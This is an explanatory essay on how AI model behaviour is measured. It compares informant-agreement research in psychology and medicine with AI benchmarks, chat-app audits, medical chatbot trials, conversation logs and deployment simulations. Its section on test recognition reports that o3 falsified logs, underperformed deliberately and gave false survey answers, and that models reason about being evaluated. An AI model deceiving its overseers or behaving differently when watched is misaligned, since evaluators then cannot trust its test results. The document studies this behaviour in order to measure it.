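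Van Aken and colleagues tested whether a planning task and self-ratings measure different constructs by checking what else each was related to. The task was the Tower of London, in which patients work out the fewest moves needed to rearrange coloured beads on sticks. Scores on it were related to verbal memory, processing speed and intelligence, but not to psychotic symptoms or daily functioning. The self-ratings showed the opposite pattern. Some of this apparent evidence for two constructs may reflect how patients judge themselves, because they also rated their own depression, anxiety and daily functioning, and patients who judge themselves harshly would tend to do so on every questionnaire. This explains the link with psychotic symptoms less well, because an interviewer scores those.

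Another explanation is that task scores are unreliable, meaning that the same people would rank differently if they took the task again. *The reliability paradox* explains how this can happen even with famous laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they slow down when the word "red" appears in blue. Experimenters value the task because nearly everyone slows down. But suppose everyone slows by 90 to 110 milliseconds, and a single session measures this with an error of 20 milliseconds. The average effect will appear in every experiment, but the ranking of individuals will be mostly noise.

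Psychologists have a standard formula for how far unreliability weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the task × reliability of the rating)

If a rating has a reliability of 0.9 and a task has a reliability of 0.4, the square root of their product is 0.6. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.30, and the median of 0.19 in Toplak and colleagues' review would correspond to a true value of about 0.32, which is still low. If the task and the rating measured exactly the same thing, a correlation of only 0.19 would mean that the task's reliability was about 0.04 and its scores were almost random. Unreliable tasks therefore probably explain part of the weak agreement but not all of it. Some tasks are better than others. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) reports that its tests of attention control were reliable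 and correlated with one another, although the researchers deliberately left out tasks like the Stroop, which are scored as a difference between two reaction times.

The remaining explanation is that the raters are biased. A teacher may be lenient with a charming child, or an exhausted parent may notice only the bad days. Family relationships matter too. According to *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies*, several studies have found that parents' and children's accounts of the child's problems differ more in families with more conflict.

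### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate differences between traits from differences between methods. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. In the example below, the 0.18 and 0.17 come from Pastorino and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. High scores mean good executive function on every measure, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

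| | Task: inhibition | Task: memory | Teacher: inhibition | Teacher: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: inhibition | (0.50) | | | |
| Task: memory | 0.25 | (0.60) | | |
| Teacher: inhibition | 0.18 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Teacher: memory | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The correlations of 0.18 and 0.17 are each between two measures of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske wanted such correlations to be well above zero, which would show convergent validity, and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. Here the latter are 0.10 and 0.08, so the matrix only just passes.

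Finally, the same-trait correlations should exceed those between different traits measured by the same method, but they fall far short. The different-trait correlations are 0.25 for the tasks and 0.75 for the teacher, so the teacher's two ratings are nearly interchangeable. She may be giving her general impression of the child twice, or the two problems may really go together in a classroom.

A second teacher who knows the same class would help to decide between these possibilities. With that addition, each explanation of weak agreement predicts its own pattern of correlations:

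| Explanation | Same task, taken twice | One teacher, two traits | Two teachers, same trait | Task and teacher, same trait, corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different constructs | high | moderate | high | low |
| Unreliable tasks | low | moderate | high | high |
| Biased raters | high | high | low | low |

More than one explanation can be true at once, so real data will seldom match a single row. In the invented matrix, correcting for unreliability raises 0.18 to only 0.27, which counts against the idea that unreliable tasks are the whole problem. Pastorino and colleagues' data can't settle the question of bias, because only one teacher rated each child. For privacy reasons, they also kept no record of which teacher rated which child, so they couldn't check whether a strict teacher marked down a whole class.

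### Agreement between informants

In 1987 Thomas Achenbach and colleagues combined 119 studies in which two or more people had described the same child's emotional and behavioural problems. The informants' reports agreed only at low to moderate levels, according to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* describes a later meta-analysis of 341 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.28, with 0.30 for visible problems such as aggression and 0.25 for inner ones such as anxiety. Informants who knew the child from the same setting, such as a mother and father, agreed more than a parent and a teacher did. In the Italian preschools, parents' and teachers' overall ratings correlated at 0.26.

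The traditional response to such disagreement is to treat it as error and look for what the reports have in common. *Associations Between Reward and Future-Related Orientations and General and Specific Mental Health* summarises reviews by Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues, who argue that the disagreement can also reflect real differences in how a child behaves in each setting. The greater agreement within a setting supports this view but isn't conclusive, because parents also discuss their child with each other and may come to share the same mistakes.

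Helena Kraemer and colleagues suggested in 2003 that researchers could make use of disagreement between informants by choosing ones who differ in known ways. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* tests this approach, called the Satellite Model, with adolescents, their parents and observers from outside the home. Suppose an adolescent rates his own social anxiety at 1.5 standard deviations above average, an outside observer rates it at 1.2 and his mother rates it at 0.3. In a simplified version of the calculation, the average of the three ratings (1.0) estimates the trait. The gap between the observer's rating and the mother's (0.9) estimates the effect of the setting, and the gap between his own rating and the average of theirs (0.75) estimates the effect of perspective. He seems to be an anxious boy who is less anxious at home and feels more anxious than he appears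 to others.

The weakness of this calculation is that it produces three such numbers from any three ratings, even inaccurate ones. If the mother isn't paying attention, her mistake will count as a calming effect of home. Researchers need additional evidence, such as direct observation in both places, to tell a difference between settings from one informant's error.

### What other people know better than the person

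Informants can also know some things about a person better than the person does. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Simine Vazire, 165 people rated their own personalities, were rated by four friends and up to four strangers, and then took a series of behavioural tests. The participants were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety, but their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. For traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, everyone did about equally well.

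Vazire explained the pattern by how observable a trait is and how much people care about having it. Friends can't see a worry that someone keeps to herself, and most people would like to be clever, which distorts their judgement of whether they are. *Incremental Validity and Informant Effect from a Multi-Method Perspective* holds that the combined judgement of several people who know someone well is more reliable than that person's own account. Given Vazire's explanation, this is sensible advice about intellect but not about private fears.

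### Who the informant is and where to set the threshold

Doctors who use informants to help diagnose dementia often have little choice about who comes to the appointment, so Chingono and colleagues examined whether it matters who the informant is. They recruited 240 patients aged over 70 from general practices around Bristol, all with concerns about their memory or thinking, and compared the informants' answers with a specialist's diagnosis. When the researchers treated an average IQCODE score above 3.3 as abnormal, the questionnaire correctly classified 95% of the patients with dementia (its *sensitivity*) and 38% of those without it (its *specificity*).

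Friends appeared to be the most accurate informants. They correctly identified 11 of the 14 patients without dementia (79%), compared with 20 of 60 for spouses (33%) and 6 of 24 for adult children (25%). Chingono and colleagues conclude that friends performed significantly better overall, but the groups rated different mixes of patients. Among patients without dementia, most of those who came with friends had normal cognition, while most of those who came with adult children had a milder impairment. If the friends had rated the adult children's mix of patients and made errors at the same rates, their specificity would have been about 62%, though that estimate depends on only four patients with milder impairment. The friends' perfect sensitivity is also weak evidence, because only four of their patients had dementia. The study included only four siblings.

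The study gives better evidence that informants don't come to the clinic at random. Among patients with dementia, 43% came with an adult child, compared with 15% of those with normal cognition. Who came with a patient was therefore a clue to how ill the patient was, before anyone had answered a question.

The choice of threshold also affects accuracy. On the 16-question IQCODE, a score of 3 on an item means no real change. A patient whose wife marks four items as slightly worse and the rest as unchanged gets an average of 3.25. She would have to mark twelve as slightly worse for the average to reach 3.75. *Cognitive tests to help diagnose dementia in symptomatic people in primary care* (Creavin, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of one study at two thresholds. The last two columns below apply these results to an imaginary 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have dementia.

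| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 100% | 76% | 100 | 216 |
| 3.7 | 75% | 98% | 75 | 18 |

Raising the threshold avoids 198 false alarms but misses 25 patients, or about eight false alarms avoided for each case missed. A doctor deciding whom to send for further tests might reasonably prefer 3.2, while one who had to act on the questionnaire alone would want the higher threshold. The informants' answers are the same in both cases, so calling them accurate or inaccurate only makes sense for a given threshold.

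Accuracy also varies between groups of patients. Chingono and colleagues used a slightly higher threshold than 3.2, which should have raised specificity, but their specificity was half as high. One probable reason is that more than half of their patients without dementia had milder impairment.

### How AI models differ from pupils and patients

The correlations in this research describe differences among hundreds of people, but an AI researcher may have only a dozen models to compare. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.19 between test scores and users' ratings would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.43 to 0.69. Comparing behaviours within a single model will often be more practical. For example, a researcher could check whether the failures most common in tests are also the ones users report most.

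Researchers can pool the ratings of many users. Even if two users' ratings of a model correlated at only 0.28, like those of a child's informants, the average of 100 users' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.97 by the standard formula for pooled ratings. But pooling removes only the errors that differ between users, so if most people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will get good ratings no matter how many people a company asks.

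AI testers can also repeat a task many more times than child psychologists can. A four-year-old who played Spin the Pots two hundred times would get better at it or lose patience, but a tester can start the model afresh for every attempt and average the results. This removes much of the unreliability that weakens task scores in people. If a model's averaged scores still disagree with its users' reports, chance variation between attempts is unlikely to be the reason.

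Changes over time are harder to judge from users' reports, since a company can update its model without notice. But unlike a doctor, who can't go back and test a patient at a younger age, a tester can send the same request to both the old and new versions if the company has kept the old one.

Most users also know a model only from short episodes. Someone who has asked a chatbot three questions about his tax return cannot judge how often it invents rules, but he can report that it invented one and copy out what it wrote. Such a report is more like a witness statement than a BRIEF-P rating, so researchers will probably learn more by asking users what happened in a particular conversation than by asking them to choose between "never", "sometimes" and "often".

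## Experiments that keep the model and change the setting

A child psychologist can't easily find out why a boy waits his turn in the clinic but not in the classroom, because the two places differ in dozens of ways. AI researchers can get much closer to a controlled comparison by putting the same question to the same model, or very nearly the same one, and changing one feature of the setting. They have varied how the question reaches the model, who describes the problem and acts on the answer, and whether the model recognises that someone is testing it.

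### The API and the chat app

For the Stanford audit, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through the API and the chat app to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini between March and May 2026. Six of their nine benchmarks test general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense. Because chat apps are slow to query, the researchers cut these six from 28,659 items to 858 especially informative ones. They also used BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups, and AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions.

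The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It uses posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item pairs a post whose writer the forum supported with a version told from the other person's perspective, so that the writer is at fault. The model's responses to a pair count as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. Its score is the share of pairs in which it avoids this.

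The researchers took several steps to rule out other causes of a difference. They submitted each question by both routes within seconds, so that a company couldn't update its model in between. They used one network and one subscription plan per company, turned off memory and personalisation, and started each trial with a fresh browser profile. They also disabled tools such as web search, except in Gemini, where search couldn't be disabled, so they told it by both routes not to search. They converted the app's formatted replies to plain text, scored both sets with the same software and ran everything five times.

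On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6). The API was also more consistent. When the researchers compared two runs of the same question, both were right or both were wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app. All seven systems did worse in the app, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points, but the gap depended heavily on the benchmark:

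| Benchmark (average of seven systems) | API | App | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert facts) | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a word in a sentence refers to) | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
| AITA (sycophancy) | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

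Without AITA, the average gap would be only about 2.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, siding with both writers in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. An API-based estimate of how often the app flatters people would have been about half the app's rate. But GPT 5.3 Instant was, if anything, slightly less sycophantic in the app, and it scored about three points higher there on HellaSwag, so testers can't apply a standard correction to API scores. BBQ also measures a tendency, but its gap was small, so tendencies don't always change more than abilities.

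GPT 5.4 Thinking showed the largest gap in ability, with its WinoGrande score falling from 94% to 75%. This figure may be unreliable because the gap varied by about 11 points from run to run (a standard error of 4.9 points across five runs), far more than any other gap in the study. A fault or an unusual configuration in some of the runs could have caused this variation.

The route also changed which systems looked best. The correlation between the seven systems' rankings through the API and in the app averaged 0.52, but it was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and only 0.07 on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. Every system scored between 97.9% and 99.1% on GSM8K through the API, a gap of about three questions out of 237, so any small disturbance would have reordered them.

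Wang and colleagues suggest that moving from the API to the app can lower performance as much as going back a whole model version. They compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 (with its reasoning turned off) and found an average difference of 4.5 points, slightly less than the gap between the API and the app for GPT 5.4 Thinking. However, that average ignores which model did better on each benchmark. When gains and losses are allowed to cancel out, the newer model scored 1.3 points lower than the older one. The gap between the API and the app is therefore about as large as the changes between versions on individual benchmarks, but the comparison doesn't show that using the app is equivalent to using an older model.

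The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding the system prompts that circulate online for five of the systems. This made the API almost as inconsistent as the app, with agreement between runs falling from 97.2% to 95.4%, but it didn't bring the API's accuracy closer to the app's. Across the 45 comparisons listed, the average distance from the app's score is 3.8 points without the system prompt and 4.2 with it. (The main text gives 6.5 and 6.4, which don't match the list but lead to the same conclusion.) Some scores moved much further from the app's. GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score, for example, fell from 88% to 63%, while the app scored 91%. On AITA, the system prompt brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to the app's result, but it made Claude Opus 4.6 less sycophantic, even though the app was more sycophantic than the API without the prompt.

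Changing the randomness settings made no clear difference, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. But the researchers tried these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were modest, so the settings might still contribute to the large gaps on AITA.

The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues could match the app's models to the API's only by their names and the companies' documentation. If a company runs a cheaper variant in its app, some of the gap comes from the difference between the models rather than from the app. It is also unclear whether every question went into a new chat, as the researchers state in their main text, because an appendix describes BBQ questions following one another in a single session. They repeated BBQ with isolated questions on two systems and got similar results, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

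The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole route and can't separate the effects of its parts. The researchers also disabled memory and search, which are part of what makes the app different. A person who leaves search on may well get more correct facts from the app than a researcher gets from the API.

### People working with a model

Every prompt in the Stanford audit contained all the information needed for the answer, but a real user has to decide what to mention and then what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other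 doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

In 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later had models play the patient instead of people.

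| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of people with a model | no clear difference from people with a model |

People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. On their own, the models could name one almost every time.

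A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so some of the loss occurred because the models had too little information about the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users left out important information in their first message. Only seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later.

More information was lost after the model had replied. A relevant condition appeared in roughly two thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some users relied on the model's manner, including one who explained that "the AI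 seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain. In another case, two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and GPT-4o told one to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean commented in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences". The wording may explain the different advice, but a single pair of messages can't establish that, because a model can also give different answers to the same message. The researchers would have had to send each message many times to tell these explanations apart.

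Bean and colleagues also compared test scores with results from users, which almost no benchmark designers do. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the matching questions with its users' performance. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

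Simulated patients were not much better as predictors. They behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their success at choosing an action was weakly related to that of real users, and their success at naming conditions showed no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But a developer relying on the simulation would have expected users to name a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, nearly twice the real figure.

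heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* quotes an outside expert who finds the comparison with models alone somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote those queries. This is a fair criticism of the 94.9%, since no patient supplies a complete case in a doctor's words. The figure is best read as an upper limit on what the models could have contributed. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between people with a model and the control group, which is the more important one for deciding whether the models helped.

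Other limits are harder to dismiss. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 for taking part, so they had less reason than a frightened patient to describe the symptoms fully or read the answers closely, though fear might also make people worse at both. The models are also old now. One of the Oxford researchers replies, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems. That is some reason to take the trial seriously, but not to apply its percentages to current products. A newer model that asked better questions could reduce the first loss, and one that gave a single clear recommendation could reduce the second.

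Some trials with other kinds of users have found a benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did.

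The results for qualified doctors are less clear. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews two randomised trials of GPT-4. In one, 50 doctors reasoned about diagnoses, and scores were two points higher with access to the model (confidence interval −4 to 8). In the other, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, and access raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence that such access helps clinicians "limited and mixed".

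One plausible explanation is that a model helps most when its user knows enough to describe the case properly and judge the reply, but not enough to solve the case alone. Medical students facing a rare disease fit this description. Members of the public lack the knowledge, and experienced doctors have less to gain. This is only a guess, because the trials differ in their cases, models and scoring as well as in their users. Researchers could test it by giving all three groups the same cases and the same model.

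Trials like these can isolate the effect of giving people access to a model, because random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects. They can't separate the model's contribution from the user's without further evidence, such as the transcripts. In a sense the two contributions aren't separate, because an exchange can fail when the model needs a complete history and the user doesn't know what a complete history contains.

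### The wording of a case and the form of the answer

Trials with people are slow, so researchers have also studied newer models by changing the script of a test. A dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, gave them a reason to do this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 cases, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. The main result was that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the study didn't reflect typical use, because the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026).

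Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the 51.6% failure rate came from the format of the test. The original instructions required the model to answer with a single letter, ask no clarifying questions and use only the information in the message. The rate was also based on only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 variants, and 33 of the 64 responses were failures.

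In their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma emergency to five models in two formats, 25 times each. The content was the same, but the model had to answer either with a letter or in its own words:

| Model | Correct with a letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
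| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Across all 17 scenarios, the models were right 70.1% of the time with natural messages and free answers, and 63.6% of the time with the exam-style format. This seems to support OpenAI's objection, but the researchers wrote new scenarios for this study with the help of language models and changed several things at once, including the system prompt.

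Their second study was stricter, and its result was in the opposite direction. They had a language model rewrite the 60 original cases as patients' messages without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked every rewrite. They replaced eight that the doctor found had changed the content or the urgency. Six models then answered in four formats. With the original prompt, 81.8% of answers were within the range that the original researchers accepted. Removing only the test instructions made little difference (80.6%). The rate was slightly lower, at 78.7%, when models answered the rewritten messages freely, and highest, at 84.4%, when they had to answer the same messages with a letter.

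On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt, 21% with rewritten messages and a forced choice of letter, and 50% with rewritten messages and free answers. In every free-answer failure, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The graders, which were also language models, had to fit this advice into one of the four levels, and they classified it as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". A doctor who reviewed a sample of difficult answers from the whole study rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe.

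Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. They see this as normal chatbot behaviour that a single-turn test can't score. Their view is reasonable, but such advice is safe only if the patient does the check and understands the result. The Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that patients reliably would, since its participants often left out information even though a model could ask for it.

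OpenAI's objection is therefore only partly right. Changing a test's format can turn complete success into complete failure on a particular case, but making the test more natural doesn't consistently improve the results. The study can't show how ChatGPT Health itself would have done, because the product wasn't available in the researchers' region. Of the four emergency cases in their basic form, ChatGPT Health got one wrong in the original data. The design also can't fully separate a change in what a model recommends from a change in how graders classify it, because each format produces a new answer.

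### Recognition of a test

A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to manipulate than the route or the wording. To show that this recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to raise or suppress it while keeping the task the same. They can't just compare runs in which the model mentions a test with the other runs, because the most artificial scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most tempting. The two groups would then differ in more than recognition.

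The available causal evidence concerns *alignment* tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when misconduct would be advantageous. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post from OpenAI, reports that the company's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. The post cites earlier experiments by Schoen and colleagues, which found that this recognition causally affected how often the model misbehaved. It also cites Redwood Research, a safety organisation, as reporting that recognition influenced test results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post supports the claim that recognition can distort test results, but it doesn't give the direction or size of either effect, so testers can't use it to correct their results.

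OpenAI's own experiments deal mainly with *metagaming*, which it defines as reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario's story. In one experiment, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. They gave both versions to copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Mentions of the evaluation became more common as training went on, but only in the version that rewarded poor performance. Both versions told the model it was being evaluated, so the increase can't be due simply to the model getting better at spotting tests; the incentive also mattered. However, the experiment changed the incentive and measured the reasoning, so it doesn't establish how the reasoning affected the model's behaviour.

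Comparisons between stages of training provide weaker evidence. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from before its safety training with the released model. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming and misconduct moved in the same direction in both tests, but safety training could have changed each separately.

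Evidence from an earlier stage of training suggests a looser connection between recognising a test and behaving differently. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs. Yet in a test of whether the model would give a false copy of its survey answers to a safety board, the rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model look better than it is, because the model can misjudge what the tester wants. It might conclude, for example, that the right response to a dangerous instruction is to obey it.

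All these figures depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought. If the released o3 recognised the log test but no longer wrote this down, the fall to 2.7% would be misleading. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet distinguish this possibility from a real improvement in the model's motives.

Invented numbers show what a good causal estimate would allow. Let r be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, m₁ its rate of misconduct when it does, and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. The rate that the tester observes is

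observed rate = r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀

Suppose a model recognises the test in 50% of runs (r), and shows the behaviour in 2% of those runs (m₁) and 10% of the others (m₀). The tester observes an overall rate of 6%. The rate in the same situations in use would be close to 10%, because OpenAI found metagaming to be far rarer there than in its tests. If recognition made no difference, m₁ and m₀ would be equal and the test result would need no correction. An experiment that suppressed recognition in every run would estimate m₀ directly, provided the method didn't affect the model in other ways. That is hard to check, because any change large enough to alter what a model recognises may also alter how it reasons about the task.

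### Effects and prevalence

All of these experiments estimate a difference between conditions. Like stress tests, they can't measure prevalence, because the researchers decided how often each kind of situation would occur. Suppose, as a rough approximation based on Claude Haiku's 56% on AITA, that the app sides with 56% of users who describe a quarrel in which they were at fault. If one conversation in 1,000 is of this kind, the app will wrongly support a user in about 56 of every 100,000 conversations. If one in 50 is, it will do so in about 1,120, though the experiment's result would still be 56%.

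The medical studies have the same limitation. Bean and colleagues assigned their ten scenarios at random, so a bleed around the brain came up about as often as any other complaint, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues' emergency figures depend on two diseases. These choices make sense for detecting dangerous mistakes. But a company that wants to know how many of its users get dangerous advice also needs to know what they ask, how they word it and how often they come back with more information.

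## Conversation logs and simulated deployment

Companies that run chatbots have logs of what users ask, how they word it, how often they come back and what the chatbot replies. Their researchers can use these logs to count how often a behaviour occurs without choosing the prompts themselves. The logs are the most direct evidence of prevalence, but only for behaviour that is visible in the text.

### Public collections and private logs

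WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. According to Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), it contains a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. In the random subset they used, about 67% of conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, comes from websites where visitors tried and compared various models in 2023.

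Anyone can read these conversations in full, but they come from an unusual group of users. People who look for a free demonstration site and agree to have their chats published probably differ from a nurse using her hospital's assistant, or a man asking about a rash he is ashamed of. The conversations also predate chatbots that routinely search the web or carry out long tasks.

Developers have far more conversations, and more recent ones, but have to protect their users' privacy. In 2024, Anthropic described one way to do this, called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model labels each group, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. They can learn, for example, that many people want help with job applications, without reading anyone's application.

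In 2025, Anthropic published a study that used similar methods to identify the values its model Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Practical values such as helpfulness and professionalism were common. Rare groups of values had labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", and Anthropic thought these probably came from users who had got round the model's safeguards. Researchers can find behaviour like this in logs even if no test designer has thought of it. It is harder to tell what the common values show about Claude, because a model that helps with a covering letter will express professionalism whatever its own tendencies are.

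To count a known behaviour, developers usually run a grader over a sample of replies. The grader's mistakes matter more here than in a benchmark, because most of the behaviours are rare:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true prevalence, s is the share of real cases that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will flag about 18 replies per 100,000, eight real cases and ten false alarms. Missed cases lower the measured rate. *CARE* (2026), which describes an AI system for customer service, acknowledges that its rate of confirmed failures depends on how many failures its screening catches, so the rate is conservative and not an estimate for all conversations.

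### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript shows what the user typed, which may not include what he wanted or what he did next. The log of the dog owner's conversation would end with the advice about scissors, so it would not record whether the dog looked presentable on Saturday or whether it bit him. If he never raised the subject again, he might have succeeded or given up on the app.

The Oxford medical trial shows how large this gap can be. Many participants' final answers left out a relevant condition that had come up in the conversation, so a grader who saw only the transcripts would have greatly overestimated how many people learned what they needed to know. Researchers can partly fill the gap by asking users to submit their purpose and verdict with the conversation.

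Graders also miss errors that can't be detected from the transcript. OpenAI tracks "fabricated facts", which it defines as presenting information as true when the model's chain of thought indicates that it isn't. Its graders found this in 322 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The rate of false statements could be far higher, because a reply that is simply mistaken doesn't meet the definition.

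### The five steps of a deployment simulation

Logs describe models that are already in use, but OpenAI's deployment simulation uses them to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. If model X is about to replace model Y, the procedure is as follows.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
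2. X writes the next reply, in an environment made to resemble the real product.
3. An automated system searches X's replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and count how often each one occurs.
5. After the release, they apply the same graders to X's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

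The forecast for a behaviour c is the share of the simulated replies that show it:

r_c(X → Y) = (X's replies that the grader labels c) / (all of X's replies in the simulation)

The arrow points from the model that writes the replies to the model whose conversations supply the openings. If the grader finds harassment in 30 of 300,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of cases and 1 to the number of replies, so that the forecast isn't exactly zero for a behaviour they never observe.

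The forecast will be accurate if X's users start conversations much as Y's users did, and if X behaves in the simulation as it would in the product. The first assumption could fail because a more capable model may attract harder tasks. X also continues from whatever Y said earlier in the conversation, so it never influences the conversation over several exchanges. This matters for behaviours that develop gradually, such as encouraging a lonely user to depend on the chatbot.

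Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. Simulating later turns requires simulated users, who can be poor substitutes for people. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an AI agent completed 61% of its tasks with human users, but 7% with one simulated user and 70% with another. Adding turns could therefore introduce more error than it removes.

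### The test on GPT-5 models

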